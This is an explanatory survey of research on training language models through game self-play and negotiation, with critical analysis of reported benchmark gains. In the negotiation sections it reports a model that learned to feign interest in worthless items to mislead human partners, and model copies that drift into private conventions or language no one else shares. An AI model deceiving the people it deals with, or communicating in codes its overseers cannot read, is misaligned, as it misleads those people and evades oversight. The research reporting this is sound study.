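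Self-play seems to have taught the model something more general than a list of moves for familiar positions, and harder versions of the training games give clearer evidence of this. The researchers compared the self-play model with one trained to imitate winning games by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. At Kuhn poker, the self-play model's win rate fell from 53.9% with three cards to 50.1% with five, while the imitation model's fell from 43.6% to 28.6%. At tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, the self-play model fell much further, from 54.3% to 27.3%, but stayed ahead of the imitation model's 17.8%.

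### Scores on reasoning benchmarks

The main claim is about tests that involve no games. The table gives averages over the eight benchmarks. The imitation models were trained on 25,000 of Qwen3-32B's winning games, though Liu and colleagues don't state the number for the last two models.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
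| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 74.1 | 71.9 | 75.9 |

Self-play beat imitation on every model. Doubling the expert games to about 52,000 didn't improve Qwen3-4B-Base's imitation score, which stayed at 39.7. When Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three random seeds, self-play averaged 44.5 with a spread of 0.5, and imitation averaged 39.6 with a spread of 0.4, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. Self-play on poker alone produces most of the gain, scoring 43.4, compared with 41.3 for tic-tac-toe alone and 40.0 for negotiation alone.

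The gain depends heavily on the starting model. The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other three, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained 2 points or less. Qwen3-4B-Instruct may have gained less than the 1.8 points shown in the table, because the eight scores that Liu and colleagues list average 74.3 before self-play and 75.3 after it, a gain of 1 point. Three of the eight scores fell.

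Some of this could be a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores above 90% on a test has little room to improve. But that can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.0 points, since it started lower than any other model in the table. A likelier explanation is that base models can often solve a problem without presenting the answer properly, and training on games teaches them the presentation that other models have already learned elsewhere.

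The base models' scores also depend on how researchers measure them. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scores 65.8 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in one of Liu and colleagues' tables and 73.4 in another. The model trained on poker scores 76.4 in both, so its gain is either 10.6 points or 3.0. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, the untrained model's prompts included a few worked examples before each question, while the trained models' prompts included none. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the examples. Examples usually help a base model, so the gain on those two tests probably looks smaller than it is.

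Ordinary post-training also comes close to SPIRAL on the games themselves. The standard instruct model, trained without game self-play, wins 57.6% of its games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while the SPIRAL model wins 59.5%.

### Is the model reasoning better?

To look for the mechanism, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the model's written reasoning from 290 poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems into recurring patterns. One pattern was calculating expected values. For example, a player who holds a jack and faces a bet works out that calling loses two chips and folding loses one, and so folds. During training, the share of reasoning with such calculations rose from 15% to 78% in games and from 12% to 28% in mathematics solutions. Another pattern, going through a problem case by case, appeared in 72% of game reasoning and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training.

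These figures show that the model's writing changed in both settings. They don't show that the change made its answers correct. Liu and colleagues print a mathematical example of each pattern, and two of the three are wrong. In their example of case-by-case analysis, the model looks for whole numbers that satisfy

m² + 2 · 3^n = m(2^(n+1) − 1)

The model tries n from 0 to 3, finds the solutions m = 6 and m = 9 at n = 3, and wrongly rules out every larger n, since n = 5 gives two more solutions, m = 9 and m = 54. In the expected-value example, the model averages products of numbers taken from a shuffled set of six by multiplying their separate averages. This is valid only for independent quantities, and two different numbers from the same set aren't independent. GPT-4.1 was looking for a way of arguing, which a model can pick up without learning to use it properly.

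*STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the change in style. Five graduate students rated game reasoning on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written it. The base model averaged 2.48 and a SPIRAL model 3.24 for using general concepts rather than rules of thumb about the game. Even so, Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning can't favour the reasoning most likely to help elsewhere. For example, "king beats queen" wins poker hands just as well as an expected-value calculation does, even though it's no use in algebra.

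In a blog post about the work, Liu and colleagues claim less than the phrase "teaching reasoning" suggests. They say that the pretrained model already has the useful patterns, and that competition selects and strengthens them. If so, gains should be large in models that don't yet use these patterns reliably and small in models that do, which is what the benchmark table shows.

### Attempts by other groups

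Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL with its official code, on the same base model and games. The average over the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points, which is less than half the 9.2 that Liu and colleagues report. The starting scores in the two papers match to the decimal, so Feng and colleagues probably copied them instead of testing the untrained model again.

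About half of the total gain in the rerun comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, which rose from 24.3 to 42.3. The other seven rose by 2.5 points on average, although AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems. Feng and colleagues used SPIRAL as a baseline for their own rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from it. Their method adds GPT-4's ratings of the reasoning to the result of the game and reaches 43.3. It therefore lacks one of the attractions of self-play, a reward that needs no judge.

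*MARSHAL* (2025), another paper on self-play in games, compares SPIRAL with the post-trained Qwen3-4B. SPIRAL scored 91.6 against 90.2 on mathematics problems and 40.4 against 37.9 on GPQA, and the two tied at 40.0 on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. SPIRAL's average over all seven tests is about 1 point higher, which is close to the corrected gain for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. *GameSmith* also reports steady gains from SPIRAL's three games on Qwen3-4B-Base. Other groups have therefore found the effect, but only the original experiments show the full 10-point gain on a base model.

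### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Another reason for caution is that a large gain on a Qwen model doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of training with unreliable rewards, reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

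Researchers disagree about the cause. One possible cause is memorization. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the largest shifts from such training on MATH500 and Minerva Math, the benchmark that dominates Feng and colleagues' rerun. Liu and colleagues point out that their games contain no mathematics, so training on them can't leak test problems. But the model may have seen the problems earlier, and any training that makes it write orderly solutions could help it recall them.

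The format of the question is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen base models score much lower when the question comes in the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. Much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score the model had without the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes how sensitive Qwen's mathematics models are to the wording of the prompt. The two MATH500 scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base suggest that it is sensitive to the test set-up too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a more general account, in which even random rewards will sometimes reinforce something useful that a model can already do and make it more reliable.

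Several results suggest that SPIRAL does more than this. OctoThinker-8B-Base gained 8.0 points, although it is built on Llama, a family that random rewards hardly help. SPIRAL also raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 6.2 to 13.3 on AIME 2025, a test on which the gains from random rewards largely vanish. The model trained against Gemini had to learn the same answer format in order to win, yet it got worse at mathematics, so format alone can't easily explain why self-play helped.

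Experiments with logic puzzles also show that training with rewards for correct play or correct answers can improve performance on other tasks. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on logic problems and found that it improved on other tests. Random rewards and rewards for the answer format alone didn't reproduce this improvement, though the model had already had post-training and so had less to learn about format than a base model does. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on puzzles went from solving 16% of a set of hard mathematics problems to 36%, given 32 tries at each. By contrast, *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internal workings of smaller models trained on games, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and concluded that they had become better at using what was already in the input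 but hadn't learned to reason beyond it.

Liu and colleagues also combined SPIRAL with ordinary training on 12,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 34.0 before training, 44.5 after games alone and 46.0 after mathematics alone. Games followed by mathematics reached only 46.5, and mathematics followed by games reached about 48. If the two kinds of training improved different skills, combining them should have helped much more than either alone. Games still added around 2 points to a model already trained on mathematics, close to what they added to the instruct and reasoning models, but mathematics training would probably have supplied most of the 10-point gain on the base model as well.

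## What do mixed sets of games add?

Training on all three of SPIRAL's games raised the benchmark average only 1.1 points more than training on Kuhn poker alone. But all three games are competitive, and the only reward is for the final result. MARSHAL (October 2025) adds a cooperative two-player game. Stratagem (Feng et al., April 2026) keeps SPIRAL's games but uses GPT-4 to weight each one.

### A cooperative game among the competitive ones

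MARSHAL trains Qwen3-4B, an already post-trained model, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. In Hanabi, each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and the two try to play the cards of each color in ascending order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to point out every card of one color or number in the partner's hand. The mini version has eight cards in two colors and a top score of 4. Both players receive a point for every card that either plays correctly, so the game isn't zero-sum.

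The other two games aren't strictly zero-sum in MARSHAL either, because both players can earn bonuses. A valid action earns 0.05 and a short reply earns up to 0.5, while an invalid action brings a penalty of 10 and ends the game. With the length bonus, a model trained on tic-tac-toe lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games to overlong replies, compared with 20.4% without it.

### Which turn gets the credit

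MARSHAL modifies GRPO, which in its simplest form compares a player's total reward with the batch average and applies the difference to every turn. MARSHAL counts only the rewards from a given turn onward:

R_k = r_k + r_(k+1) + … + r_K

A_k = R_k − mean(R)

Here r_k is the reward on turn k, K is the last turn, and the mean covers all turns by the same player role in games of that kind in the batch.

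Suppose a batch holds two games of Mini Hanabi. Consider only the first player's three turns in each, ignoring the bonuses. In one game, the player gives a hint, plays a correct card for one point, and discards. In the other, the player scores nothing.

| Turn in the scoring game | Reward | Reward from this turn on | Advantage from the whole game | Advantage in MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 0 | 1 | +1/2 | +2/3 |
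| Correct card | 1 | 1 | +1/2 | +2/3 |
| Discard | 0 | 0 | +1/2 | −1/3 |

(The whole-game column leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) The discard no longer gets credit for a point that the player had already scored. But its negative advantage doesn't mean it was a bad move, because a single average covers early and late turns. Late turns have fewer points left to earn, so their returns tend to fall below the average whatever the player does, which adds noise to the updates.

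An older version of GRPO normalizes each reward before adding them up. In the scoreless game, that would penalize the first turn three times as much as the last because more turns follow it.

In tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, the result comes at the end, so every turn has the same future reward, apart from the small bonuses. MARSHAL therefore can't identify the winning move in those games any better than SPIRAL can, and its method should matter most in Hanabi. The results roughly matched this prediction when the researchers trained on the same three games with SPIRAL's estimator, RAE, instead. On a scale where 100 is perfect play, the Mini Hanabi score fell from 54.3 to 24.9, while the tic-tac-toe score fell from 53.1 to 48.4 and the Kuhn poker score rose from 40.1 to 42.1.

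Taking the mean separately for each role serves the same purpose as RAE, but uses the current batch instead of a running average. Removing this separation hurt the model trained on Kuhn poker, whose score at Leduc Hold'em fell from 63.0 to 28.6. It had less effect on the model trained on Hanabi, where both players share the points. None of these runs collapsed as SPIRAL did without RAE, even though MARSHAL rewards short replies. The difference may be due to MARSHAL's KL penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.2, since SPIRAL has none. However, MARSHAL also started from a post-trained model.

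### Results on held-out games

For each training game, the researchers tested each model on a harder, related game. The models played against search programs in Connect Four and a near-equilibrium strategy in Leduc Hold'em. In Simple Hanabi, which has three colors, each model partnered with itself. The untrained model's scores below are its raw results converted to the paper's scale, and the scores for competitive games are averages over the two seats.

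| Training games | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 38.2 | 13.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 22.8 | 43.0 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 20.2 | 63.0 | 29.4 |
| Mini Hanabi | 16.3 | 46.2 | 33.9 |
| All three | 20.0 | 54.6 | 36.8 |

The model trained on all three games improved at every held-out game, but it came first only at Simple Hanabi. At the other two, the specialist trained on the related game did better. *MARSHAL* gives the largest held-out improvement as 28.7 points, in Leduc Hold'em. That figure matches the lead over SPIRAL, which did worse at this game than the untrained model. The gain over the untrained model is about 16 points.

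### Results in debates and teams

The researchers then tested the models in two systems where several copies of a model work together on a question. In MAD, short for Multi-Agent Debate, copies argue opposite sides before a judge. In AutoGen, an assistant and a second agent develop the answer together. The table gives averages over seven tests of mathematics and knowledge.

| Model | Alone | In debate | In AutoGen |
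|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| MARSHAL, tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| MARSHAL, Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, Mini Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| MARSHAL, all three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The model trained on the mixture scored highest in both multi-agent systems, beating the best single-game model by 1.0 points in debate and 0.6 in AutoGen. When models worked alone, SPIRAL and the tic-tac-toe specialist scored higher than the mixture-trained model. This fits the researchers' view that models learn to deal with other agents by playing games. When the researchers sorted the failures in debates on GPQA, errors such as ignoring the other side fell by 11.5 percentage points, while formatting and similar errors fell by about 7.

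Some of the larger individual gains rest on few questions. The mixture gained 10 points on AIME in AutoGen, which is three of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. On GPQA, it gained 7.6 points in debate but lost 4.5 when the model answered alone. The test has 198 questions, so chance alone can easily move a score by 3 or 4 points.

The researchers also trained against fixed opponents, and the results complicate the case for self-play. A model that learned Kuhn poker against the exact equilibrium strategy then lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The researchers call this overfitting, but losing every game suggests the model could no longer produce valid moves in other games. An equilibrium opponent also doesn't punish a player for bluffing with the jack too often or too rarely.

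Self-play's advantage at new games did not carry over reliably to reasoning. A model that learned tic-tac-toe against a search program was much worse at Simple Hanabi than one that learned through self-play, scoring 12.2 against 29.8. But it averaged 65.9 on the seven reasoning tests when working alone, higher than any other model in the table. Among models trained on Kuhn poker, the self-play model did better on the reasoning tests, averaging 61.4 against 59.9 for the one trained against a fixed opponent.

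### Did the cooperative game make the difference?

The researchers trained another model on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, without the cooperative game Hanabi. It scored 75.2 in debate and 80.3 in AutoGen, 0.7 and 1.8 points below the model trained on the full mixture. They conclude that cooperative games are necessary for cooperative tasks and help by more than adding data.

The experiment doesn't establish that. The full-mixture run used 384 trajectories per step, 128 from each game (a trajectory is one player's record of a game). The paper doesn't give the competitive run's batch size, but if that run also used 128 per game, it trained on a third fewer trajectories per step. Nearly three-quarters of the difference in AutoGen comes from three problems, two on AIME and one on AMC. The model trained only on Kuhn poker, a purely competitive game, scored 81.5 in AutoGen, the same as the Hanabi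 specialist.

Adding Hanabi doesn't seem to have harmed competitive play. The model trained on the full mixture scored higher than the competitive-only model at tic-tac-toe (53.1 vs. 48.8), Connect Four (20.0 vs. 17.9) and Leduc Hold'em (54.6 vs. 30.0). It scored lower at Kuhn poker (40.1 vs. 47.6), but the difference is less than 0.02 chips per hand, too small to detect in 1,000 games.

The large difference in Leduc Hold'em is hard to interpret. The model trained only on Kuhn poker scored 63.0 and the one trained only on tic-tac-toe scored 43.0, so it's odd that the model trained on both scored 30.0. The same thing happened in Mini Hanabi, where the two single-game models scored 45.0 and 50.5 and the model trained on both scored 24.5, below the untrained model's 30.0. Differences between training runs may be as large as the effect of the mixture, and the paper gives only one result for each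 set of games.

### Weighting games by how they were reasoned

In Stratagem, Feng and colleagues try to favor reasoning that could also help outside the games. They replace SPIRAL's advantage with

A = A_game · φ + β · ψ

where A_game is the usual advantage, φ measures how well the reasoning might transfer and ψ measures how it develops over the game. GPT-4 rates the reasoning on three counts for φ: abstract concepts (α), a clear structure (σ) and general principles (ρ). Each rating is 0, 0.5 or 1, and they combine as

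φ = 0.35α + 0.35σ + 0.30ρ

A rule such as "king beats queen" would get a φ near 0, and an expected-value calculation would get a φ near 1. Ratings of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 give a φ of 0.675, so about two-thirds of the game's advantage would count. For ψ, GPT-4 gives separate scores of −1, 0 or +1 for whether the reasoning deepens, adapts to the opponent and stays coherent, weighted 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. The coefficient β is 0.2. GPT-4 rates only a sample of games and the rest receive the batch average, which keeps the cost to about $100 per run.

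The weight φ also applies to losses. A losing player takes the full penalty if it reasoned abstractly and almost none if it relied on rules of thumb. If abstract reasoning won and lost equally often, φ wouldn't make it more common. Only ψ rewards a style of reasoning regardless of the result, and the total reward is no longer zero-sum because both players can earn ψ.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, Stratagem beat Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL on eight of nine benchmarks. The differences ranged from a loss of 0.8 points on Minerva Math to a gain of 15 on AMC-23, with an average of 5.2 and a median of 5.0. About two-thirds of the total gain comes from AMC-23 and two AIME tests, where Stratagem solved 11 more problems out of a combined 100. The gains of 5.0 on MATH500 and 3.9 on MMLU-Pro are less affected by chance because those tests are much longer. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the gains over SPIRAL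 on five benchmarks ranged from 0.3 to 7.5 points.

Both parts of the formula seem to contribute. On the eight non-coding benchmarks, SPIRAL averaged 37.5, the version with only φ averaged 40.8, and the full Stratagem method averaged 43.3. But β = 0.2 was the best of five values on these same benchmarks, and the other four averaged between 38.9 and 41.7, so some of the final gain may come from picking the best run. The 43.3 is also slightly below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues originally reported for plain SPIRAL, so Stratagem's advantage depends on which SPIRAL result is used for comparison.

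Feng and colleagues also trained Stratagem on each game separately. It averaged 42.0 with Kuhn poker alone, 40.7 with tic-tac-toe and 40.4 with negotiation. The mixture's average of 43.3 is 1.4 points better than the best single game, close to the 1.1-point gain in SPIRAL. Most of the gain again comes from three problems, two on AIME 2024 and one on AMC-23, and the remaining six benchmarks improved by only 0.3 points on average.

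### More games, or more training?

*GameSmith* (October 2026) separates the two, though it uses imitation rather than self-play. GPT-5 wrote new games inside templates that fix how scoring and hidden information work. A second model also programmed each game from the same written rules, and the researchers rejected a game if the two programs gave different results. The remaining games and the three SPIRAL games made up 29 families.

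The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself. When they raised the number of game families from 4 to 23 and kept the number of trajectories fixed, the average score over 13 benchmarks rose from 59.1 to 63.5. The largest gain came between 4 and 8 families. With all 29 families, the score rose with the number of trajectories up to about 1,000 and then stayed flat. In imitation training, variety helps, and beyond a fairly small amount of data it helps more than adding trajectories.

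The evidence from self-play is less clear. The researchers continued training the imitation models by self-play, either on SPIRAL's three games or on the larger collection. The table shows how many points self-play added.

| Starting model | Three games, RAE | Large collection, RAE | Large collection, CRAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | +1.9 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.4 | +1.7 | +2.8 |
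| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | +0.2 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | +1.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

With RAE, the larger collection added less than the three games on three of the four models, probably because each baseline had too few games to learn from. CRAB, the researchers' replacement, sets the baseline to

b = (n · ȳ + κ · m) / (n + κ)

where ȳ is the average result of the n other plays of the same game from the same seat in the batch, and m is a prediction from earlier games with similar rules and sizes. With n = 4 and κ = 4, the two count equally, so an average of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.1 give a baseline of 0.3. CRAB also subtracts an estimate of how good the player's position was before each move.

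With CRAB, the larger collection of games improved three of the four models more than the three games did. But the columns for the two sets also differ in estimator and starting point, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Self-play also contributed less to the gains than imitation did. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 45.5 to 62.5 with imitation, then to 64.9 with self-play.

Training on a broad set of games can also help without any opponent. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 tasks, such as puzzles and arcade games, in which the model earns a score through its actions. It then solved 63.5% of a separate set of reasoning problems, more than the same model solved after training on mathematics or code.

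All of these systems mix their games throughout training, so their results don't show whether the order matters. The models that trained on several games by self-play had between 4 and about 12 billion parameters. The largest MARSHAL model, with 8 billion, scored 2.6 points higher than the untrained model in debate and 3.9 higher in AutoGen, which is about as much as the 4-billion-parameter model gained. GameSmith used a 32-billion-parameter model to help check the new games and to play games for smaller models to imitate, but the researchers didn't train it. These experiments give no evidence on whether frontier developers train their models this way.

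## What happens when the game is a negotiation?

In Taboo, whatever one player wins the other loses. In a negotiation, both players can gain because they value things differently, and both get nothing if the talks fail. Neither knows the other's valuations, so they can find a good trade only by revealing something about what they want, but a player who reveals too much may get a worse deal.

Even good negotiators will sometimes fail to agree. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite a 1983 theorem by the economists Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that, in general, no bargaining procedure achieves every worthwhile trade when the players' valuations are private, they are free to walk away and nobody subsidizes the deal.

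Some training games don't reward mutual gains. SPIRAL scores Simple Negotiation as a win, draw or loss, so a trade that helps both players can't raise their combined reward. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) also includes a negotiation game with five resource types among its adversarial tasks.

### Dividing seven objects

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few books, hats and balls. Each has a private list of item values, which total 10 points for the whole collection. They exchange messages, then each privately submits the items it will take. If the two proposals add up to the whole collection, the players get their items; otherwise, both score zero.

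*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game. One of its examples has three books, three hats and one ball. Player A values each book at 2 points and each hat at 1, while Player B values each book at 1 and each hat at 2. Both value the ball at 1.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, turn this into three different games by changing the reward to

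R = X + λ · Y

where X is the player's own points and Y is the other player's. With λ = 0 the game is semi-competitive, as in the original. With λ = 1 it is cooperative, and with λ = −1 it is strictly competitive, or zero-sum.

| Division | Semi-competitive (A, B) | Cooperative (each) | Strictly competitive (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the books and ball, B the hats | 7, 6 | 13 | +1, −1 |
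| A takes the books and hats, B the ball | 9, 1 | 10 | +8, −8 |
| A takes the hats and ball, B the books | 4, 3 | 7 | +1, −1 |
| No deal | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the cooperative objective, the first division is as good as any, and the players can find it by telling each other their values. Under the semi-competitive objective, A would prefer the second, but B gains only one point by accepting it. Under the strictly competitive objective, the first and third divisions are equally good, even though the third wastes almost half the available value.

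The strictly competitive game also gives the players no reason to agree. A player can guarantee a score of at least zero by asking for all seven objects, since the other player must then either submit an incompatible proposal or give everything away. No division of these seven objects gives both players the same score, so any deal leaves one of them worse off than no deal.

### Early negotiators

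Lewis and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved it by reinforcement learning against a fixed copy of the imitation model. They kept the copy fixed because when they updated both models, the language drifted away from human English.

Some of the models learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one game, only the two hats were worth anything to the model, at 5 points each. It first asked for everything except the ball, and the human partner refused. It then gave up the worthless books as if this were a compromise, and got the full 10 points while the human got 6. This model also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation, so the tactic may be due as much to planning as to training.

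Reinforcement learning made the model bargain harder, which raised its average score against the imitation model it practiced with from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, its average score fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because the share of games ending in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. The trained models tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often chose to score zero rather than give in.

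In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) improved models' bargaining without changing any weights. Two models haggled over a balloon priced between $10 and $20. A third model read the transcript and wrote three suggestions, which one player received in its prompt for the next game. Claude-v1.3's average selling price rose from $15.40 to $16.98. Suggestions picked at random from ten the researchers had written raised it to $16.89, so the advice didn't need to be specific to the game. Over several rounds of feedback, sellers got higher prices but closed fewer deals.

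### Ten rounds of self-play

Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal, giving it the rules but no example games. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, and each game produced one transcript from each player's side. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the transcripts that scored above the round's average before starting the next round. This resembles SPAG, except that both players' transcripts from a game can be used.

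The filter's effect changes as the model improves. At first the average semi-competitive score was 0.4, so any transcript with at least one point passed. Only 6.8% of games, or about 34 out of 500, ended in a deal, and the first round mostly taught the model to copy those games. Once the average reaches 5.8, a transcript needs at least 6 points to pass. Both sides of the 7–6 division above would pass, but only A's side of the 9–1 division would.

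The researchers also had the models play 1,175 games with people and paid the people according to the points they earned. They ran up to ten rounds of training and tested the model from every other round.

| Objective and partner | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive, a person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
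| Cooperative, a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, a person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

When GPT-3.5 played a copy of itself, its score rose about 14-fold under the semi-competitive objective and 17-fold under the cooperative one. When it played with people, its score rose 6-fold and 2.5-fold, respectively. The cooperative model started higher with people because they helped it, for example by suggesting what to propose. The multiples are large mainly because GPT-3.5 started so low. GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 against itself without any training on the game, and perfect play between copies would average 7.5 and 15.

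The cooperative model's score with people peaked at 11.6 before the tenth round, and the 64% deal rate was measured after that round. The maximum average score is about 15, so a score of 11.6 requires deals in at least 77% of games. A 64% deal rate limits the score to about 9.6, so the model's score had probably fallen below 10 by the tenth round.

### More deals or better deals?

Dividing the average score by the deal rate gives the average value of a deal. For the semi-competitive copies, this was about 6 points both before and after training, so almost all of their 14-fold gain in score came from reaching deals more often. The cooperative copies' score rose 17-fold because they reached deals about 13 times as often and each deal was worth about 1.3 times as much on average.

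Semi-competitive games with people show the same pattern. A deal was worth about 6.0 points to the model before training and 6.4 after. Liao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the number of training rounds and the score, but the correlation fell to −0.04 when they left out games without a deal. About two-thirds of deals were *Pareto-optimal* before training, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing, and the share was slightly lower afterward. When copies of the model played each other, a correlation of 0.34 remained among completed deals, so the copies may have become slightly better at bargaining with each other in ways that didn't help with people.

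The model probably learned mostly to play the game coherently. Before training, it often invented objects, forgot what the objects were worth to it or submitted a proposal that contradicted what it had just agreed to. GPT-4, as judge, found such problems in 27% of messages in the semi-competitive game before training and 6% after. These figures also include lies about an object's value, so the drop doesn't show whether the model became more honest.

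After fine-tuning on 300 human games from the original dataset, GPT-3.5 scored 5.3 against itself and 4.8 with people. Self-play then raised these scores to at most 6.2 and 5.7. But self-play requires some initial skill, and Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B earned too few points in the first round to improve at all.

When failed talks score zero, a model can raise its score by reaching more agreements rather than better ones. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses this rule for two copies of a model with conflicting personas, which must agree on a response to a prompt, so a higher score there could also just mean more agreements.

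### When copies develop a private convention

Of the three objectives, only the strictly competitive one has a theoretical guarantee for self-play, yet it gave the worst results. Positive scores were so rare that Liao and colleagues also kept games that ended in a deal worth zero for training. Copies of the model then reached deals with each other more and more often, but the model did no better against GPT-4. In early tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal.

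The model had learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own. Suppose A and B agree that A will take the three books and the ball, and B will take the three hats. Each should then submit its own share. If both submit the other's share, the proposals still add up to the whole collection, so the software accepts them and gives A the hats and B the rest. But if A does this with a partner that submits its own share, both ask for the hats, and neither scores anything.

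Self-play doesn't correct such a mistake because both copies of the model make it. Liao and colleagues blame the small number of rewarded games, since a few lucky successes with a bad strategy can make up much of the training data. Refusing to deal is reasonable in the strictly competitive game, so a low deal rate alone wouldn't show that the model played badly. But the model failed even when it had agreed to a deal.

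The drift away from English that Lewis and colleagues saw is a less obvious version of the same problem. Two copies of a model can start to communicate through phrases or habits that nobody else shares, while their scores keep rising.

Testing a model with unfamiliar partners can reveal a private convention. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, has each model negotiate with a copy of itself (*mirror-play*) and with other models (*cross-play*). A much better result in mirror-play would suggest such a convention. In Liao and colleagues' semi-competitive games, the trained model reached a deal with its copy 96.4% of the time but with people only 76.5%. Some of that gap is human error, because people didn't always read long messages in full.

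*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) reports no such gap for two frontier models. As a seller, Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 against itself and 0.513 against another buyer, while Terra scored 0.503 and 0.504. Their training, whatever it was, hadn't given them a useful private code for this game.

### Copies that learn to be greedy

A shared habit can also leave both players worse off, even when it is easy to understand. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 point each to the other. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values them more. Each player sends a message, then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins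 in proportion to their requests.

The players score the most in total when the one who values the coins more takes them all. The roles even out over many rounds, so each player then averages 50 points. But if the high-value player asks for all ten coins, the low-value player can get five instead of none by also asking for ten. The low-value player then gains 5 points and the high-value player loses 50. If both players always ask for everything, each averages 27.5.

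Ordinary self-play led to that result. The copies truthfully told each other which hand they held, then asked for all the coins. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all learned to do this.

Piche and colleagues compared greedy models with cooperative ones, trained on the sum of both players' rewards. They also adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which replaces the player's usual advantage in round t with

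A₁(t) + β · γ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A₁(k)

where A₁ is the player's own advantage, A₂ is the opponent's, the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ gives less weight to more distant rounds and β sets the strength of the added term. If the player has recently done better than expected, the sum is positive and the update favors moves that help the opponent. If it has done worse, the update favors moves that hurt the opponent. The result is close to tit-for-tat.

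| First player | Second player | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

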